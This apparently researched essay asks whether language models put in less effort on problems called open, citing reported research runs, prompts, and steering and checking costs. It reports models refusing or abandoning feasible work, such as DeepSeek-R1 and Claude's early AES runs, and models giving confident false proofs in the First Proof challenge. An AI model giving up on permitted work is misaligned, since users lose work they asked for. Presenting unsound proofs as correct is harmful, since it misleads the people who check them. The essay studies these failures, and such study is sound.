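A model's failure to mention a source is also weak evidence that its idea is new. Wood notes that the model's paper did not properly credit closely related ideas in earlier work. A language model's training data probably included that work, so the omission is weaker evidence of independent discovery than it would be for a human author. A trace can help identify a model's sources if it names some that the finished paper omits. For example, the rewritten trace refers to constructions by Farshid Hajir and Christian Maire, which the mathematician Victor Wang takes as likely evidence that the model drew on work by them and Ravi Ramakrishna.

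Checking for novelty requires a search outside the trace, and even that can miss earlier work. In the work on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude's agents downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already found the result. Anthropic's first post credited four mathematicians with the recent advance that Claude's proof built on. Three days later, Anthropic updated the post and linked to a revised paper with more historical context. The new version also credited Aryan, whose work preceded theirs.

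## Testing whether calling a problem open makes a model try less

No published experiment appears to show that a reasoning model tries less when the prompt calls a problem open. The idea is plausible, since the sum–product solver disowned its disproof partly because experts believed the conjecture, and mathematicians have seen models cite humans' failed attempts instead of looking for a proof. But a model that gives up on a famous conjecture may be reacting to the word "open", to the conjecture's fame or to the mathematics itself. An experiment could isolate the effect of the word by changing it and keeping everything else the same.

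### One problem, four framings

The cleanest design takes problems with known answers and varies only what the prompt says about their status. The wording in this table is invented:

| Framing | Sentence placed before the same problem |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "Here is a mathematics problem for you." |
| Known to be solved | "This mathematics problem has a known solution." |
| Contest | "This problem comes from a mathematics contest." |
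| Possibly unsolved | "This mathematics problem may still be unsolved." |

Because every problem has an answer, researchers can grade all four versions. They should also record abstention, since accuracy falls whether a model declines to answer or answers wrongly. Trace length is the most direct measure of effort. Expressed doubt is the hardest outcome to interpret, because a model may repeat in its trace that the problem is unsolved, which would be scored as doubt in a word count.

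A test that uses only easy or very hard questions could miss a real loss of effort. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that the length of a model's reasoning affects accuracy mainly on questions the model solves some of the time. On easy questions accuracy stays high at almost any length, and on the hardest it stays low.

Every framing, including the neutral one, needs an added sentence of about the same length. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a few hundred tokens of distracting text shortened the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B by 18% on average. One sentence is much shorter than that, but matching the lengths takes little effort.

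### The Math Self-Doubt pilot

*When Math Models Think a Problem Is Unsolved* (Sai, 2026) reports a pilot of this design for a project called Math Self-Doubt. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model without long reasoning traces, answered 20 solvable problems once under each of the four framings. Sai then repeated the neutral and open framings with an instruction to give the final answer before the explanation.

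| Run | Correct, neutral | Correct, open | Rise in self-doubt score with open framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original format | 12 of 20 (60%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 1.85 points |
| Answer first | 11 of 20 (55%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 0.60 points |

Abstention rose by 5 percentage points in the original run, a difference of one problem. Sai concludes that much of the accuracy gap came from the prompt's format and from how the scoring software extracted answers, and warns that the dataset is too small and too specific to one model to support broad claims.

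That caution is right, and it applies to the explanation as well as the gap. The original gap was three problems. Even if the open framing turned three right answers into wrong ones and changed nothing else, an exact test would give p = 0.25. The gap then closed because the model solved one fewer problem with neutral framing and two more with open framing, which could also be chance.

The answer-first format also makes a model without a separate trace commit to an answer before it writes any working, which removes the effort that the label might reduce. A reasoning model would still write its trace first, so the format would be a fairer control there.

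Sai also ran 20 prompts on questions that were truly open or lacked necessary information. The model expressed much more doubt and abstained more often on these, as it should. But under the contest framing, it sometimes gave a definite answer even though none was available. A framing that makes a model more willing to answer can also produce more false answers, and a test needs unanswerable questions to detect them.

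### How many problems a test needs

Suppose a label lowers the share of problems solved from 60% to 50%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a test at the 5% level. If the attempts are all independent, the number needed per framing is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The first factor is about 7.85, so n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 385.

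Giving the model the same problems under both framings usually reduces this number, because differences in difficulty between problems cancel out. The calculation then depends on D, the share of problems with a different result under the two framings:

n = 7.85 × (D − 0.01) / 0.01

If the label turns 15% of the problems from solved to unsolved and 5% go the other way by chance, D (the share of problems whose result changes) is 0.20 and the test needs 150 problems. If the two results are unrelated, D is 0.50 and the test again needs 385 problems, so pairing doesn't reduce the number needed.

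Repeated attempts help as well, but 385 attempts at 20 problems are not 385 independent attempts. A label may matter for some problems and not for others, and no number of repeats on the same 20 reveals what happens on the rest. With m attempts per framing at each problem, the number of problems needed is

7.85 × (τ² + 2v/m) / 0.01

where τ is how much the label's effect varies between problems (as a standard deviation) and v is the variance of a single attempt's result around that problem's own success rate. With τ = 0.10 and v = 0.12, one attempt per framing requires 197 problems and 394 runs. Eight attempts per framing require only 32 problems but 512 runs. Repeats are therefore worth paying for when suitable problems are scarce.

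Even a large test of accuracy can miss a large drop in effort. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) ran language models on open conjectures and found that the share they resolved rose by around ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. At that rate, a model that put in half the effort would lose only about three points. Detecting a fall from 30% to 27% takes about 3,550 independent attempts per framing. A few dozen paired problems would probably be enough to detect a halving of effort from token counts, so token counts are a better first measure of whether a model tries less.

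### Problems that a model recognises

A model may recognize a famous problem as open without being told. Leaving the word "open" out of a prompt about the Collatz conjecture, for example, doesn't conceal the problem's status, so comparing prompts with and without the label will tend to understate the label's effect. Calling a textbook theorem unsolved instead may only lead the model to treat the prompt as a trick.

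Obscure problems avoid most of this difficulty, and *OEIS Open* contains many. Its 492 conjectures concern number sequences from an online encyclopedia. An earlier project selected them using Gemini, with instructions to leave out famous open problems. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the 492, at an average cost of about $10 each, and a computer checked every proof.

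Those 147 conjectures would suit a framing experiment on any model trained before the proofs appeared. A prompt could describe them as open, as solved or as neither, and Lean could grade the results. The paired example above requires almost exactly that many problems. The neutral condition would need fresh runs, because the model resolved some of the 147 by luck and would often fail on a second attempt.

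### Larger studies of related labels

The closest large study, *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, tested how models respond to hints that a problem may be unsolvable. It gave seven models, three of them reasoning models, 313 ordinary mathematics problems and 1,102 altered versions with missing or contradictory information. One prompt allowed the answer "unsolvable", and a stronger one added that the problem was "highly likely" to be unsolvable. As the hints grew stronger, abstention rose sharply on the flawed problems but rose much less on the solvable ones, where it stayed low even when the stronger prompt misled the models.

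This study is the best evidence against the idea that models give up as soon as a prompt suggests failure, but it may not apply to open problems, because a model can't tell from a conjecture's wording whether anyone has solved it. The study also reports abstention but not whether the models wrote less or made more mistakes on the solvable problems.

Models may try to answer too often. According to The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems*, the best model in one benchmark, GLM-5, correctly flagged just under 50% of the flawed problems, while the Qwen3 models flagged less than 3%. More computing power helped the models solve problems but did not help them recognize when a problem had no answer.

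Other framing effects differ between models, so a result from one model may not apply to another. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) is a useful template for testing this. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 the same logic problems as bare constraints and as descriptions of biological evidence. Given the bare constraints, the models found the best solution in 43 and 46 of 48 cases, respectively, so the problems were within their reach. Changing the scientific framing had a larger effect on the Claude models than on the GPT models. The paper reports each change with a confidence interval computed by resampling whole cases, which avoids treating versions of the same case as independent.

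A stronger claim is that models do worse, or refuse outright, when a problem is labelled "open". One source given for this claim is a short paper summarised as "Open Math", which accompanies *UnsolvedMath*, a collection of 1,146 problems that includes 632 from Erdős as well as the Millennium Prize problems. Running models on such a collection can show how often they refuse, but without an answer key it can't show that the label made their answers worse. Showing that the label causes refusals would also require running the same problems without it, because the models may be refusing because of the problems themselves.

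One experiment on real open problems comes closer to testing this, although it varied the instructions and not the label. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro attempt six open Erdős problems in Lean with a limit of $150 per attempt. A single attempt with detailed prompts did better than six attempts with one-line prompts. The detailed prompts told the model not to give up just because a problem is open, but they also described the tools and set rules for disproofs, so the gain could have come from any of these.

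### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

It can be hard to distinguish a model that won't finish a task from one that can't, as an argument from 2025 shows. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. The models could use up to 64,000 tokens, and the researchers analysed 25 attempts at each size.

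Accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Traces grew longer as the puzzles grew, but became shorter near the point of collapse, although the models had plenty of tokens left. This shortening was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Giving the models the solution algorithm made no meaningful difference. Shojaee and colleagues took the results as evidence of a basic limit on reasoning models.

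Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the models had declined to write out very long lists of moves. In a replication by another user, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens, which gives the following lengths:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Fits in 64,000 tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
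| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |

When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they mostly got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials to draw firm statistical conclusions. Lawsen also pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, and that the original scoring had counted models as failing when they didn't solve them.

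In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the largest Hanoi puzzles and the impossible River Crossing cases but kept their conclusion. Their main new argument was that the models made mistakes early. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. If a model were only cutting its list of moves short, the moves it did write should be correct.

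This shows that refusal can't explain all the failures, but the others don't have to come from a collapse in reasoning. If a model makes a random slip on 1% of its moves, its first mistake comes at around move 100 on average, and it completes 255 moves without error only about 8% of the time. Lawsen's program test also has a weakness, because many textbooks include code for the Tower of Hanoi, and a model can reproduce that code without being able to carry out the steps.

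Models probably failed both by refusing to try and by lacking the ability. *AI models need moral support to make discoveries* (2026), a blog post, quotes an example of refusal in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote that generating all 1,023 moves for ten disks by hand "is impossible". The post also describes an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model whose tendency to refuse had been edited out. That model readily attempted the eight-disk puzzle but went wrong about halfway through, which showed that it lacked the ability to solve it.

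According to the post, newer models reliably do long tasks by hand, such as counting to 100 in two languages. They are also much better at writing code for them, and it is hard to get GPT-5.6 Sol to work by hand at all. So the old puzzle is no longer a good test of whether a model gives up.

Newer models don't generally refuse open problems, either. With a budget of $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a random sample of 100 from *OEIS Open*. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 82 harder problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, and GPT-6 Astra solved 14.0% of them on average. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), the first instruction for each randomly chosen conjecture was just to "make a sustained attempt to prove or refute" it. None of these studies compared prompts that called a problem open with prompts that didn't, so a model could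 still be trying less than it would on a problem it believed to be solved.

### Why a model might give up

There are four common explanations, and different experiments would support each of them.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human writing about open problems | The label shortens work even on easy, invented problems |
| Outdated beliefs about what AI can do | The effect shrinks when the prompt describes recent AI proofs |
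| Training that rewards short answers | The effect grows when developers penalize length more heavily |
| Accurate knowledge of output limits | The effect disappears when the prompt states a generous limit |

Some indirect evidence supports imitation. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on a classic psychology experiment in which people avoid a gamble when the choice is described in terms of gains but accept it when the same choice is described in terms of losses. The model almost always chose the safe option under both descriptions when the prompt didn't name the effect. When the prompt named it, the rates of choosing the safe option under the two descriptions differed by 62 percentage points on the textbook scenario and 79 points on invented ones. The name alone seems to have led the model to act out the expected result. The words "open problem" could likewise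 lead a model to imitate how people write about such problems, respectfully and without giving a proof.

Imitation could also make a trace longer. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) points out that training may pair harder problems with longer worked examples, in which case a model that copies them would write more when it expects difficulty. The paper adds that rewards for correct answers also shape trace length, so imitation can only partly explain it.

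According to the blog post about moral support, models underestimate themselves because most of their training text dates from before AI systems proved research conjectures. The post says that a model asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis won't try, and Anthropic's early AES runs also began with refusals. But Claude made a long attempt at the hypothesis in August 2026 when a staff member asked it to. The request or the model may account for the difference. If outdated training text is the cause, the problem should fade as reports of AI discoveries enter the training data, and a simple test would be to compare successive models from one developer.

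A reward for short answers would shorten traces under every framing, so it can't explain an effect of the label unless the label also lowers the model's estimate of its chance of success. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 0.01 points per thousand tokens. An attempt that takes 20,000 tokens and succeeds 30% of the time earns 0.10 points on average. If the chance of success is 5%, the same attempt loses 0.15 points on average, and the model would do better to decline at once. A label that lowers the model's estimate from 30% to 5% would therefore make giving up the best policy according to that estimate, even if the estimate is wrong.

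Whether real training teaches a model to quit on hard problems depends on the reward. Ordinary GRPO, for example, favours long wrong answers over short ones. *Think Smart, Not Hard* (2025) trained audio models with a length reward that adapts to difficulty. The models wrote less overall but still wrote more on the questions they found harder. An incentive to be brief therefore doesn't have to make a model quit on hard problems.

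Knowledge of output limits can explain only some of the Tower of Hanoi failures. At 13 disks, a model would be right to say that the list of moves doesn't fit. At ten disks, the list takes about a sixth of the budget, so DeepSeek-R1 was wrong about its limits. The explanation is weaker still for open problems, because nobody knows how long the proof will be, so even a model that knows its exact limit can't tell whether the proof would fit. The agents in *OEIS Open* could also check their remaining time and tokens at any time, so a mistaken belief about the budget is unlikely to explain much of what they left unsolved.

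## Prompts and steering that keep a model working

Several results in 2026 came after a model gave up on an open problem and the person running it told it to continue. Models solved other open problems after a single short request. Telling a model to continue probably makes it work longer, but it is unclear whether this improves the work, because something else also changed in every published case.

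### The AES run

AES-128 encrypts data in ten rounds of the same scrambling step. Cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how secure the full cipher is. A researcher at Anthropic built a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and asked Claude Mythos Preview to improve on the best published attack.

Claude found nothing in its first runs. It wrote that AES with five or six rounds was "just genuinely hard" and that the target would have to change. In another message, it said it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find" in the most-studied block cipher. That may well have been true, since the attack it eventually found was not easy, but Claude was wrong to treat the lack of an easy attack as a reason to stop.

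The researcher replied that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve" and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote the harness to tell agents to look for novel ideas, and the new runs produced some ideas for attacking six rounds. When the researcher asked why it wasn't trying seven, Claude started working on seven rounds. Claude received three more substantive messages after that.

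| When | What Claude was doing | What the researcher wrote, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| A few hours later | Looking for simple attacks | The model is as good as a top researcher, and the goal is new attacks |
| The next morning | Proposing to switch to another cipher | Keep the target and find something worth publishing |
| That night | Not reported | Easy findings don't count, only proper research |

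Three days later, Claude found the Möbius Bridge. One stage of the earlier attack had to try 256 values and look each one up in a huge table. Claude devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so a single lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some other savings the whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster. Claude finished refining it after about a billion output tokens, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

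Only the first of the three messages in the table expresses confidence in the model. The other two define what counts as success, although Anthropic describes the last one as encouragement. Someone who knows that easy findings don't count has a reason to keep searching even if they doubt their own ability, and the same could be true of a model.

Much else changed between the failed runs and the successful one. Claude's agents had new instructions, a different number of rounds to attack, and notes from earlier agents to build on. They also used several hundred million tokens in three days, and Anthropic doesn't report how many the failed runs used. The early runs had ended without a result, so the researcher had to send some reply, but "continue" might have worked just as well.

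### The HAWK run

In the attack on the HAWK signature scheme, one agent rejected the key idea, but another revived it. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave project management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. The agents needed about 60 hours and another $100,000 or so. They cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

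Using several agents reduces the risk of giving up on a good idea too early, even if no single agent is more persistent. Suppose an agent wrongly rejects a good idea 80% of the time. If the agents' errors are independent, two agents will both reject it 64% of the time, and ten will all reject it only about 11% of the time. The real benefit is probably smaller, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The HAWK agents also exchanged messages, so the second agent's progress could have led the first to reconsider, but an early rejection could also have spread from one to the other.

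Anthropic's account covers only one such rejection, and it doesn't report how often agents dropped an idea that would have worked.

### The cycle double cover prompt

OpenAI tried to prevent both early stopping and shared mistakes with one long prompt. The cycle double cover conjecture, from the 1970s, is about graphs, which are sets of points joined by edges. The corners and edges of a cube form a graph. Each edge borders two faces, so the outlines of the six faces are loops that together cover every edge exactly twice. The conjecture is that every graph has such a collection of loops unless it contains a bridge, an edge whose removal cuts off part of the graph.

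GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the conjecture in July 2026. The full prompt is in OpenAI's *Prompt used for "A proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*. Its main instructions are:

| Instruction | Likely purpose |
|---|---|
| Assume that a complete proof exists | Stop the model from doubting that the task is possible |
| Don't answer that the conjecture is open, or search the web to find out | Remove the easiest honest way to stop |
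| Don't return partial results or explain why the problem is difficult | Rule out substitutes for a proof |
| Spend at least eight hours before considering giving up | Signal how much effort to make |
| Use up to 64 agents, and don't tell most of them which approach looks best | Keep the agents from all making the same mistake |
| Drop a stalled approach until an agent has a really new idea for it | Avoid repeating failed work |
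| Have adversarial agents check every candidate proof | Catch false proofs |

The first instruction also gives the model mathematical information, because it tells the model to look for a proof and not a counterexample. Under Gowers's measure of difficulty, this hint is worth at least one bit. OpenAI guessed correctly here, but the same instruction for the unit distance problem would have made the model try to prove a false statement.

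A model that may return only with a proof also has an incentive to accept a bad one, which makes the adversarial checks important. OpenAI listed specific errors for the agents to look for, such as a loop that uses the same edge twice or an argument that implicitly assumes the conjecture. But it gives conflicting instructions for what the model should do if no proof survives the checks. It first tells the model to report its strongest proved result and the remaining gap, but later forbids any partial result.

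The eight-hour minimum can't have worked as a literal time limit, because the model finished in just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. With 64 agents in parallel, that could still be more than 60 agent-hours of work. The minimum may have led the model to plan a broader search, but nobody can tell without a run that left that instruction out.

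Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of the prompt is meant to make the model put in the necessary effort. The bans and the minimum time fit that description, but more of the text covers how to organize and check the work, which could help even a model that would make that effort anyway. The prompt contains no praise, although the magazine describes the right approach as a mix of praise and stern directions.

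Thomas Bloom attributes the success mainly to persistence. He suggests that a mathematician might have tried the natural version of the key step, seen it fail and concluded that the problem couldn't be that easy, while the AI "does not get discouraged and keeps trying small variations". He also calls the proof short and elementary, and thinks someone could have found it in the 1980s. If the proof was that accessible, a much plainer prompt might have been enough.

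OpenAI may have used the same prompt on other problems, since the wording sounds like a template. The prompt introduces the conjecture as the "current task statement" and forbids searching for solutions to "this exact conjecture or benchmark". Results on any other problems, including failures, would be better evidence of whether the prompt works than this one success.

### Liam Price's prompt

Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematical training, used a much shorter prompt to solve Erdős problem 1196 with GPT-5.4 Pro. A commenter copied the prompt into pr337h4m's forum thread, *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. Price told the model not to search the internet and described the task as a test of how well it could write "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs". He asked for a full proof or disproof and reminded the model that the argument might need creative and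 novel elements. The model worked for 80 minutes.

The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Erdős gave each set a score by summing 1/(a log a) over its members a. The primes have the highest score, about 1.64. In 1966, Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that the maximum score among primitive sets containing only numbers above x falls to 1 as x grows. The best earlier bound was about 1.40. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) develops the model's method and proves a bound of 1 plus a term that shrinks like 1/log x.

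In hindsight, much of the earlier work can be seen as repeatedly dividing a number by its largest prime factor, which takes 12 to 4, then 2, then 1. The new method makes a small change by choosing the divisor at random. It takes 12 to 6 with probability 0.28, to 3 with probability 0.28 and to 4 with probability 0.44. A primitive set can contain at most one number from any such chain, so the probabilities that the chain passes through each member of the set add up to at most 1. With suitable starting points, this gives the bound on the score.

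Terence Tao, who co-wrote the paper, told Scientific American in *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves, and that there seemed to be "some kind of mental block". Price's request for novelty could have helped the model avoid those moves. It may also have helped that Price knew nothing about the problem's history, so he gave the model no reason to think it was hard. Calling the task a test may have suggested to the model that the problem had an answer.

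These explanations are plausible, but Price regularly gave Erdős problems to the model, and the article doesn't report how many he had tried. Alexeev and colleagues add that a similar run proved a second conjecture from 1966, so the success probably wasn't just luck, but this doesn't show that the wording was responsible. The model's raw proof was also poor, and experts had to work out what it meant.

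### Self-belief as an explanation

According to Anthropic, while Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, the staff member involved, Jarred Sumner, mostly encouraged it with variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself". These messages seem to have helped Claude overcome some initial scepticism.

But Claude hadn't refused to work in its first session, which produced 650 failed ideas. In the second session, its copies also ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of Python scripts. This deeper search could explain the result just as well as the encouragement does, or the encouragement could have caused it.

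AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which Gemini writes and improves programs that search for solutions. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who tried it on a new problem every day or two for several months, told Quanta Magazine that it worked better with "some positive reinforcement". His report is more informative than a single success because it draws on many problems, but it is still an impression without numbers. A proper test would have been fairly easy, because a computer can score the solutions to the problems AlphaEvolve works on.

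In *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, Sean Goedecke generalizes from observations like these. He thinks outdated training text leads models to underestimate themselves. He compares them with early coding agents, which would refuse to review every file in a project because they were imitating people, who would find the job unreasonable. He advises reminding the model that you want the hard task done, rejecting easier substitutes and reassuring it about its ability.

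Goedecke expects models to gain confidence even before developers retrain them, because they will read about AI discoveries while doing research. He predicts that this confidence would speed up discoveries even if the models' underlying abilities stopped improving, because they would use more of the ability they already have.

There is some evidence that models underestimate what AI can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a forecast in which Claude put the chance of such a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Human forecasters also did poorly, and a week before the proof they still expected it around 2035. But a low forecast doesn't show that a model will try less when given the problem. Goedecke's argument depends on low forecasts reducing effort, and the evidence for that consists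 of cases like the AES run.

His prediction also assumes that confidence mainly removes unjustified doubt. Training a model to believe it can solve anything could make it less likely to notice a flawed proof. Of his three pieces of advice, refusing easier substitutes seems the safest, because it requires no claim about what the model can do.

### Steering toward motivation

Steering could keep a model working without any message. Goedecke recommends a Substack post whose author extracted a "motivation" direction from Qwen-3.5-27B's activations and strengthened it. Goedecke calls the attempt successful but doesn't report what the model did differently or whether it solved more problems.

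Researchers usually find such a direction by comparing average activations, here between examples of persistence and examples of giving up. The examples often also differ in length and tone, so a model steered along that direction might write longer traces or express more determination without solving anything new. For example, steering QwQ-32B along the difficulty direction that Sheng and colleagues used lengthened its traces but lowered its accuracy.

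Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tried to steer persistence and four other traits in a larger Qwen model. Yap first trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a long list of features of which only a few are active at once. A linear probe then learned to predict each trait from the features. Yap converted the probe's weights back into a direction in the model's own activations:

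v = Wᵀw

where w holds the probe's weights and W is the autoencoder's decoder, which turns features back into activations. Adding a multiple of v allows finer control than switching features on or off.

Yap concludes that the five directions mostly act on one general tendency toward agency rather than five separate traits. If the same is true of a motivation direction, strengthening it could change much more than how long a model keeps trying. For example, the model might act more readily without asking permission. A convincing test would use random directions as a control, give every run the same number of tokens, and count correct solutions as well as trace length.

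### Successes without encouragement

The unit distance result shows that a model can solve a famous problem without encouragement in the prompt. OpenAI used a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, with no extra software to search through proof strategies. Scott Aaronson writes in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that Lijie Chen "simply gave GPT the problem" and that the process seems to have taken one attempt.

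The blog Bong Context (2026) describes the successful prompt as hardly more complex than "Solve this problem please". The blogger had GPT rewrite prompts for other open problems in the same style, but none of those problems were solved, even though the blogger considered them much less deep. A plain prompt is therefore sometimes enough, but copying its style may not work for other problems.

Anthropic reported an even more independent success in October 2026, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions, each with up to three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many other results depended, implied that no algorithm this fast could exist. An internal Claude model found the core of such an algorithm with no human input. No one reassured it while it worked, though its starting instructions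 could have contained encouragement.

These cases show that models don't always need moral support to make discoveries. Support may still help, since the model that solved the unit distance problem might have solved more of the other Erdős problems with a more demanding prompt.

### Guidance on the Riemann hypothesis

Human input can also be mathematical. Claude and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In the account that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he had Claude combine two quite different ideas that were already present in a simpler setting. "I guided us to the right situation", he writes, and then Claude went far ahead of him near the end.

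Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November and starts with a mathematical construction that OpenAI had just announced. He had also prepared for this problem since his student days. He therefore contributed a choice of direction that few people could have made, whereas in August Sumner left the mathematical choices to Claude.

Expert guidance may not be why Alpöge and Claude succeeded where encouragement had failed. They also had a new construction to build on and more time, and they may have used a stronger model. Alpöge's account can't show how far Claude would have got without him. To find out, someone would have to give the same model everything known on 6 October and let it work alone.

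### A test of encouragement

Even encouragement that has no effect would often come just before a success. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each day of work, whatever anyone writes to it. Its user sends an encouraging message every evening until the model succeeds, for up to five days. The model would solve the problem within five days 67% of the time, and in 70% of those successes the user would have sent at least one message beforehand.

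In practice, a message such as "keep going" also buys more computing time, because without it the run would end. A test therefore has to separate the effect of encouragement from the effect of extra work. Researchers could do this by randomly assigning runs of one model, with the same harness and the same problems, to four conditions. The success rates here are invented:

| Message when the model stops | Model may stop early | Model must use the full token budget |
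|---|---|---|
| "Please continue." | 20% | 32% |
| "You can solve this. Please continue." | 30% | 33% |

In the first column, the model gets one message the first time it stops and is then allowed to stop for good. In the second, it gets the same message every time it stops until it has used its budget or proved the result. With these figures, encouragement adds 10 percentage points when the model is allowed to stop but only 1 when it must keep working. Encouragement would therefore help mainly by making the model work longer, and automatically restarting the model would work just as well. If the last figure were 42%, encouragement would be improving the work itself.

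Further conditions could test the other things people wrote in the published cases. One message could rule out easier targets, as in the AES run, and another could mention recent AI proofs. The researchers should also include some false statements to see whether any message makes the model claim more invalid proofs.

The conjectures in *OEIS Open* would also suit this test, at about $10 per attempt. The paired example in the previous section needed about 150 problems to detect a 10-point effect. Detecting a 10-point difference between the effects in the two columns would take about 300 problems, or 1,200 runs, and cost about $12,000. Repeating the AES search 20 times with encouragement and 20 times without would cost about $4 million. Someone would then have to check the results. Checking the one AES attack that Claude found took two researchers nearly a month.

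## Deciding when a model's doubt should be believed

When a reasoning model writes "this is too hard", it may mean that it has no proof, or that more work won't produce one. The first claim is usually right, although the sum–product solver wrongly rejected its own disproof. The second is much less reliable, since Claude found the AES attack after judging the problem hopeless in early runs. Ignoring all such doubt also causes problems, because a model that never gives up will offer more false proofs that someone has to check.

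### False proofs and base rates

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 open problems. It solves 2% of them, offers a false proof for 10% of the rest, and admits failure on the others. That makes 20 correct proofs and 98 false ones, so only about 17% of its claimed proofs are correct, even though it admits failure on 90% of the problems it doesn't solve. Because there are 49 unsolved problems for every solved one, even a modest rate of false claims produces far more false proofs than correct ones.

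Checking improves the figure quickly. Suppose a reviewer, human or AI, passes 95% of correct proofs and 10% of false ones.

| Check | Correct proofs left | False proofs left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| One reviewer | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| Two independent reviewers | 18 | 1 | 95% |
| Formal proof in Lean | Up to 20 | 0 | 100% |

Two copies of one model are unlikely to be independent reviewers, because they tend to miss the same errors. If the second reviewer passed half of the false proofs that got past the first, 79% of the proofs that passed both would be correct, instead of 95%.

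The First Proof challenge of February 2026 gave a similar result on a small scale. Its organisers, eleven mathematicians, chose ten minor theorems from their own research whose proofs they had not published. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the language models the organisers tested produced confident proofs for all ten, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed.

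OpenAI's entry did better, with more human help. Its staff sometimes suggested strategies to retry, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. At first they thought six of the ten proofs were probably correct. A week later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI withdrew one of the six, the proof for problem 2, after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. So even experts who had selected the most promising proofs accepted a false one.

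In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Adamczewski and Bloom report that thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions and that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. If each system could submit one proof per problem, 40 submissions were possible, so the systems almost never declined to answer.

### The price of checking

Anthropic's AES attack cost roughly $100,000 in computing. Anthropic reports that its researchers, who are not cryptographers, then spent several hundred hours learning enough to check the result and writing the paper. At an assumed $100 an hour, 300 hours would cost $30,000, less than the computing. But FrontierMath Erdős limits each attempt to $300, so the same work would cost as much as a hundred attempts at that limit.

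The average cost of a correct proof is

(c + qk) / p

where c is the cost of an attempt, q is the chance that it ends in a claimed proof, k is the cost of checking a claim, and p is the chance of a correct proof. In the example above, p is 0.02 and q is 0.118. Now suppose that a prompt forbidding the model to give up, like the one for the cycle double cover conjecture, raises the share of problems solved to 3% but also raises the rate of false proofs to 40% of the rest. Nobody has measured this effect, so the second column below is only an illustration. It uses $300 for c and $30,000 for k, and treats the reviewer and the computer check as free.

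| How someone checks the claims | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that forbids giving up |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | $192,000 | $428,000 |
| By hand, after one reviewer has screened them | $61,000 | $81,000 |
| By computer | $15,000 | $10,000 |

Forbidding the model to give up reduces the work needed to get a correct proof if a computer can check the claims, but increases it if people have to check them. A person should therefore decide how to check a proof before deciding how hard to push the model for one.

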